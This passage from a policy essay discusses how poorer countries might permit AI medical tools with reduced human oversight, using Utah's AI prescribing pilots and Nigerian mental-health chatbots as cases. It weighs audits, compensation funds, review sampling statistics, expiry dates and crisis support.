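If no country may accept such risks alone, countries need common rules, which poor countries have reason to fear. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that countries struggle to contain AI's risks alone and that none can escape them, and they want a system centred on the United Nations. But they also complain that some countries use export controls and "technological blockades" to gain a strategic advantage. They wrote for the World Internet Conference, which is based in China, the main target of American controls on AI chips, so the complaint is not impartial. The warning is still fair, because a safety rule can also protect a commercial lead.

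India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues that "responsible openness" of AI models and fair access to computing power and data are essential for India and the Global South. The report estimates that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Henry Silverman, who teaches research ethics in Morocco, told the Fogarty International Center that the main complaint he hears from people in poorer countries is that they cannot afford the monthly fee. A ban on downloadable models would take away a free alternative.

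People in the Global South disagree about this. In the same article, Macpherson says that every research ethicist would want AI regulated, and regrets how little willingness there is to do so. Vaishnaw's government also wants a domestic AI industry, and its interests may differ from those of a patient in a rural clinic.

The objection affects what a fair rule would be, though it gives no country a right to endanger others. The rule should restrict specific dangerous capabilities, apply equally strictly to developers in rich countries, and exempt low-risk models. Countries that want the restriction should also help pay for a substitute. Running the model in the Kenyan trial cost four cents a patient, and at that rate hosted access for a million patients would cost about $40,000. Hosted access would not fully replace a model the clinics could keep, because it needs a connection and leaves them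 dependent on a foreign supplier.

Poor countries would also need votes in whatever body makes the rule. They have them under the Rotterdam Convention, but the need for consensus lets a few exporters block the listing of a hazardous chemical even when most members want it. Majority voting would remove that veto, but it would bind some countries against their will. That seems justified for a danger that could reach everyone, provided the rich countries cannot form a majority on their own.

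## Set substitute safeguards, monitoring and an end date

Suppose the clinics cannot sustain a doctor's check, patients do better with the assistant than without it, and the ministry has openly accepted a higher risk limit on fair terms, so the company's request has passed every test so far. The ministry still has to decide what the company must supply in place of the missing doctor, regulator and courts, how to detect if the assistant does worse than promised, and when the permission ends.

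### Check the risky suggestions and a random few of the rest

At a dollar a check, having a doctor read every suggestion costs about $220 for each dangerous dose stopped. But some drugs are much easier to overdose on than others. Suppose these riskier drugs account for 1,000 of 10,000 suggestions and 40 of the 50 dangerous doses. A doctor on the phone who checks only those 1,000 suggestions would stop 36 dangerous doses for $1,000, or about $28 each.

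A doctor who checked a random tenth would stop only four or five, or none if the check came after the patient had taken the drug. Random checks are still useful because they can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for. Suppose an update makes the assistant misread a drug's units in one case in 200, and the clinics see 10,000 patients a month. Reviewers who read a random tenth of the cases and recognise the fault when they see it have a 95 percent chance of finding it within 18 days. By day 18, it will have affected about 30 patients.

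The company can pay for both kinds of check through the price of the assistant. The checks can fail unnoticed if nobody answers the phone or the reviewers approve everything. The company's own reviewers may also be reluctant to report its mistakes. The ministry should therefore choose some of the reviewers, plant known errors among the cases and publish the share that the reviewers catch. Local doctors can review the cases, as they did when Agweyu and colleagues had a panel check the model's alerts in the Kenyan trial.

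### Have the buyer or funder require an audit

An independent audit can do part of a regulator's job. In its 2024 guidance on generative AI in health, WHO asked governments to require outside audits once such a system is in wide use, and to publish the results separately for groups such as older people and disabled people. It also asked governments to have an agency approve these systems, but only as far as their resources permit. The poorest countries may have no agency to require the audit.

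Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of grants, loans and procurement contracts. The deployment budget would include money for the evaluation, and the parties would agree on publication terms before there were any findings, to make suppression harder. They estimate that AI projects in international development receive $350 million to $600 million a year in dedicated funding, mostly from about a dozen institutions, and know of none that imposes such a condition. Setting aside 2 percent for evaluation would provide $7 million to $12 million a year. Donors may resist. Nkosi (2026) reports in *Governments must fund data, standards and governance before scaling AI* that Living Goods, a community health organisation, warns that donors often fund pilots, while lasting results also require money for maintenance and oversight.

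Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe their audits as small jobs on modest budgets, though they give no prices. One audit used 2,874 records from a Brazilian hospital to test Robot Laura, a system that predicts which patients will deteriorate. It found that the system underestimated the danger most often for women aged 18 to 39, which staff relying on the system needed to know.

A legal duty to audit can also achieve very little. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered published one, and those that did reported acceptable results. An auditor who hopes for more work from a company has a reason to be lenient, so the ministry or funder should choose the auditor even if the company pays. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also found that developers got no reward for fixing problems in their systems. A ministry could reward them by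 loosening a requirement only after they have fixed what the audit found.

### Put money where injured patients can reach it

A compensation fund can pay injured patients without a lawsuit. If one dangerous dose in 20 causes an injury and the average payment is $2,000, the fund needs 50 cents per patient for the unchecked assistant, compared with 5 cents if a doctor checks every suggestion. The company should pay, because its contribution would fall as the assistant gets safer. But in this example, dropping a one-dollar check raises the contribution by only 45 cents. That incentive is weak, so the ministry still needs a risk limit.

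Patients who do not know that software suggested their dose will not claim compensation, so clinics have to record each suggestion and tell patients when one has harmed them. Someone other than the company should decide claims, and the company should provide the money for them in advance in case it goes bankrupt.

The company could also agree in its contract that patients may sue it in the second country's courts. This would cost almost nothing until somebody sued, and it would avoid the kind of jurisdictional dispute that delayed the Kenyan cases against Meta. The agreement would help little if a case took ten years or the company had no assets in the country, so the ministry should also ask for a deposit or insurance. The contract should also name one firm to pay claims first. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that when the model, its documentation and the people it affects are in different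 countries, each firm can truthfully say that the obligation belongs to another.

### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that relaxes physician review in written stages. An app from Nolla Health examines photographs of an adult's face, asks about symptoms and prescribes acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400 and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot ends on 5 October 2027 (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

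The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes somewhat different stages. At first, two independent physicians approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage once the physicians have agreed with the AI in at least 95 percent of cases and the AI has missed no "hard stop", a rule that blocks patients such as minors and pregnant women. In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month. The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours and return to full review.

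The 95 percent threshold is not very demanding, since Nolla says that clinicians already agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations. The threshold also counts a minor disagreement between two creams the same as a dangerous choice. The rule about hard stops is better because it concerns the errors most likely to hurt someone.

The signed contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It forbids the company to disclaim liability for medical harm and lets auditors vetted by the state see records without patients' names. Some of Utah's conditions would be easy to copy in a country with a weak regulator, and others would not:

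| Condition in Utah | What makes it work there | In a country with a weak regulator |
|---|---|---|
| A short list of low-risk creams, with automatic blocks | Fixed rules in the software | Easy to copy, and outsiders can test it |
| No disclaimer of liability, plus insurance | Courts that hear malpractice claims | Needs a compensation fund or a deposit |
| A required level of agreement before review loosens | Officials who verify the company's figures | Needs reviewers the company did not choose |
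| Full review after a severe adverse event | Physicians who can resume checking | Needs a fallback, such as limiting the assistant to low-risk drugs |
| Expiry after 12 months | The old licensing rule applies again | Needs a contract that switches the assistant off |

Expiry is the easiest condition to copy badly because its effect depends on existing law. When Utah's exception ends, state law again requires the company to have a physician for each prescription. If the second country has no law on AI prescribing, the expiry date has no effect unless the contract specifies what must stop.

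Before signing an agreement, Utah officials also bring in outside clinical and technical reviewers and try to make a demonstration version fail, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. The pilot's legal position is still not entirely clear. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state cannot waive federal law, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs federal approval.

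### How many cases before a requirement loosens?

If a harm strikes each patient with probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the data leave plausible, which is roughly

*p* = 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Patients with no harmful event | Highest plausible rate (95 percent bound) |
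|---|---|
| 100 (end of Utah's first stage) | 3 in 100 |
| 500 (end of its second) | 6 in 1,000 |
| 4,693 (the AI group in the Kenyan trial) | about 6 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

An assistant that suggests a dangerous dose in one of every 200 cases has about a 61 percent chance of making no such error in 100 patients, and about an 8 percent chance in 500. Utah's numbers may be adequate for acne creams, since the usual harm is irritated skin and the hard stops exclude the patients at greatest risk, but they would be far too small for a tool that doses insulin.

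The Kenyan figure also offers only limited reassurance. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went to hospital, and the count of zero is right only if reviewers correctly judged that the model caused none of these events. Clinicians also stood between the model and the patients, so the trial does not establish an upper limit on the harm an unchecked assistant could cause. Agweyu and colleagues report simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare clinical events, and they decided not to extend their trial.

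A pilot can continue after a single harmful event, but it then needs about 9,500 cases, rather than 6,000, to show a rate below one in 2,000. Updates are a bigger problem, because evidence about an old model may not apply to its replacement. If the clinics see 10,000 patients a month and the company changes the model every two months, each version will be used with at most 20,000 patients. The ministry could require a new period of full review after any major update, or let the clinics keep an older version that has a long record.

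### How a temporary exception becomes permanent

Exceptions spread partly because each one makes the next look normal. Utah's first pilot let an AI renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state then approved a second pilot, for psychiatric medicines. By October it had added three more, which could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

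In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned late of the agreement for the first pilot, and it recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that each agreement is a "controlled test" and that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Public Citizen (2026) warned the office that in such pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Nolla's subscription starts at $4.99 a month, and patients pay $4 for a renewal in the first pilot, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The companies have a reason to want episodic review, because those prices probably cannot cover a physician's time on every prescription for long.

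Utah has also tightened its rules. The refill pilot could originally loosen its safeguards after 250 reviewed prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug. Now each group of drugs needs 250 reviewed prescriptions, and the state has removed two drugs from the list. State law allows a 12-month pilot at most two 12-month extensions, so the exception cannot last more than three years.

A pilot with good results should sometimes lead to a permanent rule, and Utah says it runs pilots to learn whether its rules need changing. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for US states, already proposes a permanent rule in its *Clinical AI Services Act*, which includes a standing advisory board on autonomous clinical practice. The danger is that an exception becomes permanent because clinics have let staff go and come to depend on it. After three years, the company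 can also argue that an unchecked assistant is the local standard of care.

A ministry should worry that this is happening if officials renew the exception without new data, if the number of reviewers stays flat while the number of patients grows, or if the company has stopped trying to recruit doctors. Three conditions can help prevent it.

The permission should expire unless the ministry renews it based on published evidence gathered since the last decision. The ministry should compare the assistant with what the clinics could sustain by then, which may be more than at the start. The contract also needs a wind-down period, so that clinics do not lose all help overnight.

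**A trigger for withdrawal.** Suppose the risk limit is one dangerous dose in 200 cases and reviewers read 1,000 random cases a month. They should expect to find five dangerous doses a month if the assistant is exactly at the limit. If the ministry restricts the assistant whenever they find ten or more, an assistant that stays at the limit will set off a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If its error rate doubles, the rule has a 79 percent chance of catching this within two months. A lower trigger would catch the fault sooner but interrupt a useful service more often.

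The company could commit to improving its safeguards by fixed dates, with a test in Hausa within six months, phone checks for all risky drugs within a year and a lower risk limit in the second year. A promise to "work towards" better oversight can't be enforced because nobody can tell when the company has broken it. Tying part of the company's payment to each deadline would give it a reason to keep looking for doctors.

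### When the conditions cost too much

The company may object that these conditions would end the service they are meant to make safe, and for a small service that can be true. An audit that costs $50,000 a year adds 5 cents per patient if a million people use the assistant, but $5 if 10,000 do. The model in the Kenyan trial cost 4 cents a patient to run. A network with 500 patients a month would take five years to collect 30,000 cases. Heavy conditions could therefore shut out a local developer who serves one district and leave the market to large foreign companies.

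Several small services could share an auditor and pool their records, provided they use the same version in similar clinics. A donor could pay the fixed costs. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also want evaluation to be proportionate to a system's power over people, so a tool that recommends skin creams would get a lighter audit than one that sets doses.

If the money still falls short, the ministry must compare the harm a condition prevents with the harm of losing the assistant. If the unchecked assistant spares 15 patients in 1,000 a dangerous dose, closing a service with 10,000 patients a year would mean 150 more dangerous doses each year, and an audit is unlikely to prevent that many. The ministry should postpone the audit rather than lose the service. An end date, a written trigger and a log of wrong doses cost very little, so the company can't reasonably refuse them as too expensive.

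## A full judgement: a mental-health chatbot where therapists are few

The dosing assistant advises clinic staff, who can at least ignore its advice. A mental-health chatbot talks directly to the person in distress, often at night and with nobody else involved. Nigeria is a hard case because it has very few therapists and many Nigerians already confide in chatbots.

### Nigeria's shortage

Nigeria has fewer than 300 psychiatrists for more than 200 million people, and most mental health services are in hospitals in state capitals. In August, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported a lecture in which the psychiatrist Taiwo Lateef Sheikh said that mental health gets less than 3.5 percent of the health budget. Psychiatric nurses are less scarce, at about five per 100,000 people, or roughly 10,000 nurses, according to the European Union's asylum agency, EUAA. Sheikh said that some of them end up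 doing other work.

The president of the psychiatrists' association estimates that 90 percent of mentally ill Nigerians get no treatment, according to Techpoint Africa's *How Blueroomcare provides therapy to Nigerians*. This is one expert's estimate, but it is consistent with broader research. Lilan, Mochama and colleagues put the treatment gap in low-resource settings at more than 80 percent in *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models*. In October, allAfrica reported that fewer than 3 percent of Nigerians with mental health conditions have health insurance.

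TechCabal describes Nigerians who use ChatGPT as a therapist. Others use local services such as Chat Kemi and FriendnPal, which are free according to *How Nigerians are turning to AI for therapy*. allAfrica's *Nigerian Startup Helps Young Africans Find Mental Health Support* (2026) reports the startup's claim that SereniMind, a local chatbot that also helps users book human therapists, has reached more than 300,000 young people.

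Nigeria's Mental Health Act, signed in January 2023, forbids chaining patients. The country also has a Data Protection Act, and the Lagos ruling against Meta shows that its courts will enforce privacy rules against a foreign company. Neither law sets a safety standard for what a chatbot tells a suicidal person. Attempted suicide is still a crime, and allAfrica reported in December that campaigners are trying to decriminalise it.

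### What the trials found

The first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), 106 Americans with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used it on their phones. Symptoms fell by 51 percent in those with depression and 31 percent in those with anxiety. The comparison group was a waiting list, so the trial cannot support the claim in *The first trial of generative AI therapy shows it might help* that these results equal those of human therapy.

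Staff also monitored Therabot's users. *Mental health AI chatbot rivals human* (2025) reports that staff stepped in 15 times for safety reasons, for example after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times because the chatbot had replied inappropriately. At that rate, 10,000 equally ill users would need about 1,400 safety interventions. The trial, though good evidence for a supervised chatbot, is therefore much weaker evidence for an unsupervised one.

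In the most relevant trial for Nigeria, reported in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) randomised access to an app among 1,964 women in Mexico with mild to severe distress. The app combined courses and an emotional diary with a chatbot that drew on cognitive behavioural therapy, according to BiotechHunter's *Evaluating the Impacts of a Well-Being Mobile App in Mexico*. Over six months, access improved mental health by a modest 0.3 standard deviations. With a gain of that size, a randomly chosen woman with access would be doing better than a randomly chosen woman without it about 58 percent of the time. Women with access also missed less work and were more likely to seek ordinary psychotherapy, which counts against the fear that chatbots keep people from human care.

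Angelucci and colleagues found no evidence of harm. But if about half the women had the app and none of them were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

General chatbots have done less well. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2025) randomised 60 Afghan women to plain GPT-4, GPT-4 with instructions to listen supportively, or a waiting list. Anxiety and depression fell significantly more with the instructed version than in either other group. All the women spoke English and had at least some university education, so the result is weak evidence about most Afghans. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT and with assessment alone in 185 adults, and found no significant differences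 between the groups.

Other results are weaker still. In London, researchers gave the chatbot Wysa to some patients waiting for therapy. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports that depression scores changed by 2.6 points both with and without it, though 30 of the 76 patients dropped out. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 Americans who used a model made by Slingshot AI. Symptoms fell considerably on average, but the study had no comparison group, and 57 percent of users were in a subgroup that did not respond.

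Almost none of this evidence comes from Africa. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (Lebese and Tsibolane, 2026) reviewed 52 studies of such chatbots, only one of which was in an African setting.

### Crises and lawsuits

A clinic in Ibadan, Nigeria, asked 28 patients with anxiety, depression or stress about their use of technology. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* (Lindo, 2026) reports that three of them said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or dismiss them. Three patients at one clinic cannot establish a rate or a cause, as Lindo acknowledges, and users who felt better and did not seek care would be missing from the sample. The report does show that the problem exists in Nigeria.

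Most lawsuits are American. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI for making unfounded safety claims, citing conversations that allegedly encouraged suicide or failed to discourage it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) adds that Florida had sued in June and that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law filed four more private suits on the same day as the eight states, after a dozen earlier ones. One of the new suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old. California's courts are handling many of the private cases together.

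These are still allegations, and even if they were proven, a regulator could not tell from them how often chatbots cause deaths. Dutta Roy (2026) notes in *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots* that by October 2025 OpenAI had reported more than a million users a week discussing suicide with ChatGPT. Among so many people, some would die after a conversation even if the chatbot had helped most of them.

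### Do the crisis features work in Nigeria?

ChatGPT can show users local helplines, and in May 2026 OpenAI added a feature that alerts a trusted person. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, an adult user names one contact, who must accept within a week. If software flags a conversation about suicide and trained reviewers judge it serious, the contact gets a short message asking them to check in on the user. OpenAI says the feature is available in "most countries and territories" but does not list them, so it is unclear whether Nigerians have it.

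Even where it is available, the alert helps only people who set it up before the crisis. It could also backfire in Nigeria, where attempting suicide is a crime and some families still chain mentally ill relatives. The message leaves out the conversation but mentions that suicide came up, and some users will not want a relative to know that.

Find A Helpline lists four helplines for Nigeria, so a chatbot has numbers to give, but callers may not get an answer. One 24-hour line, run by the charity She Writes Woman, has taken about 25,000 calls in ten years, or about seven a day. OpenAI's figure implies that roughly one in 800 of ChatGPT's weekly users, who then numbered about 800 million, discussed suicide each week. If a million Nigerians used a chatbot weekly and the same share discussed suicide, that would be 1,250 people a week, about 26 times the helpline's average weekly calls.

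### First proposal: a general chatbot on the same terms everywhere

A company that sold a general chatbot in Nigeria on the same terms as in the United States, with no local crisis support, could truthfully say that it applies one rule everywhere.

The residual risk still differs. An American safety case can rely on users being able to call a crisis line or see a professional when the chatbot urges them to, but many Nigerians cannot. The company would also need to show that its model recognises distress in Hausa, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Lebese and Tsibolane warn that a chatbot may miss distress expressed in isiZulu or Kiswahili idioms. The company is therefore relaxing its requirements without saying so.

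For most users the local de facto standard is no treatment, and almost any chatbot looks good compared with that. The local de jure standard is higher. In Kenya's Shamiri programme, supervised 18- to 22-year-olds are trained to lead groups of school students for four weeks, and licensed clinicians take the severe cases. Lilan and colleagues, who work for the institute behind the programme, cite randomised trials in which it reduced depression and anxiety for at least seven months. Nigeria could not offer this to everyone soon, but it could sustain a staffed phone line, so the fair comparison is with the same chatbot connected to such a line.

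Nobody yet knows whether the chatbot does more good than harm. Judging by small trials, a plain general chatbot may do little for mild distress, and its effect on people in crisis is unknown. Its usefulness for schoolwork, job applications and much else is a reason not to ban it, but doesn't justify leaving out crisis support.

Scarcity does not explain the omission. If each of those 1,250 people made an hour-long call, eight counsellors would have to be on duty at all times, which would take about 40 full-time staff. Assuming each costs $5,000 a year, the total would be $200,000 a year, or 20 cents for each of a million users. The more likely reason is that nobody makes the company pay. A Nigerian essay, *One Flag in a Config File*, argues that carmakers once exported cars with seatbelts because building two versions cost more, whereas a software company can omit a safeguard in one country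 at almost no cost. It names no company that has done so, and OpenAI's wide release of its alert is some evidence against the essay's argument.

The gains look unfairly divided even if the chatbot is free. The company gets subscribers or intimate data, while charities take the calls it sends them. The company may also profit from keeping lonely people talking. In *Is chatbot therapy better than nothing where care is scarce?*, Herkewitz interviews the researcher Briana Vecchione, who says such tools are usually built for engagement and that some users feel unsure when to stop. Crisis support at 20 cents a user is probably worth more than it costs, so omitting it looks exploitative.

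Nobody with authority has agreed to the added risk. Users accept the terms of service, but those terms do not tell them that the crisis support is missing, and people in despair are poorly able to judge what that means for them. Children are even less able to. Dutta Roy argues that clicking through the terms was only formal consent in the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old American who died by suicide after months of talking to a Character.ai chatbot.

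The company should not get this relaxation. A regulator could give it a few months to pay helplines for the calls it sends them, test crisis detection in the main Nigerian languages, and accept claims in Nigerian courts, and restrict the service if it fails to do so. The tests should include indirect hints, because Techpoint Africa reports that chatbots may handle "I'm suicidal" well but miss the vaguer ways teenagers express distress. The company should accept claims in Nigerian courts because few Nigerian families could afford to sue in California, though foreign families sometimes do. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a Canadian mother's case, and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes one brought by the parents of a Chinese national.

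### Second proposal: a purpose-built service with a local health body

Suppose a Nigerian state's health agency offers a chatbot for adults with mild or moderate depression and anxiety. Trained counsellors phone any user the software flags, psychiatric nurses supervise the counsellors, and a hospital has agreed to take severe cases.

The missing safeguard is a therapist who knows each patient. The counsellors replace part of it if the software flags the right people and the hospital has room. The agency can test the flagging before launch with planted messages. Hospital care is harder to secure, because a patient in a remote district may be a day's travel away.

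The comparison is again with supervised lay counselling, but here both it and the chatbot may need the same nurses. If a nurse can supervise either counsellors who treat 200 people face to face or counsellors who cover 5,000 chatbot users, the chatbot could do more good in total even if it helps each person much less. But it should not replace a service that works. Context's *The (AI) therapist is in* recounts how the US National Eating Disorders Association closed its helpline in 2023 in favour of a chatbot, Tessa, then withdrew Tessa within days because it had given weight-loss advice to people with eating disorders.

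The benefits probably outweigh the risks for the people this service admits. The Mexican trial is the best reason to think so, and Nigerian users would have more human help than the app alone provides. A scripted chatbot might do as much good with less risk, since it cannot invent a harmful reply, so the agency should try both scripted and generative chatbots. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found no significant difference between generative chatbots and those that select prepared replies, but had too little evidence to show that they work equally well. *Evaluation of a Guided Chatbot Intervention for Young People in Jordan* (de Graaff, Habashneh and colleagues, 2025) reports a small World Health Organization trial of a scripted chatbot combined with calls from trained helpers.

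The chatbot service does without therapists because there are too few to hire, which anyone can verify. The terms can also be fair if the supplier charges close to cost, needs separate permission to sell conversations or train on them, and lets the agency take its records to a competitor.

A public agency has a better claim to accept the risk than a user clicking a button, especially if patients help it decide. Nigeria has people who could help, such as Hauwa Ojeifo, the founder of She Writes Woman, who testified to the National Assembly in 2020 as a person living with a mental health condition. Dutta Roy proposes a review council that includes such people and can delay a launch.

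This service should receive limited permission that expires after a year. It could start with a few hundred adults, with a counsellor reading every flagged conversation and a random sample of the rest. It could then grow only while counsellors reach flagged users quickly. Unanswered alerts should stop new enrolment automatically. A randomised rollout across districts would supply the missing local evidence.

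### Where reasonable judges would disagree

Some would reject even the second proposal until a trial has measured suicide attempts. If 4 in 1,000 people attempted suicide in a year without the service, researchers would need about 5,800 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Such a trial would be about six times the size of the Mexican one, and waiting for it could leave people without the service for years. Others would accept a small unknown risk in exchange for modest relief for many people, and as with mass azithromycin, we can't settle the disagreement by calculation.

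Judges may also disagree about what to compare the service with. Many of the people the agency hopes to reach already talk to ChatGPT, so the alternative may be a general chatbot rather than nothing. That makes delay more harmful if the supervised service is safer. But Kuta and colleagues did not find that a therapy chatbot clearly beat ChatGPT, so the counsellors may matter more than the special software. If so, the agency could save money by connecting its counsellors to a general chatbot with good instructions.

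The verdict on the general chatbot would change if a large Nigerian trial showed fewer suicide attempts among its users even without local crisis support. The purpose-built service should lose its permission if counsellors cannot reach most flagged users in time, or if the same nurses and money would help more people through lay counselling.
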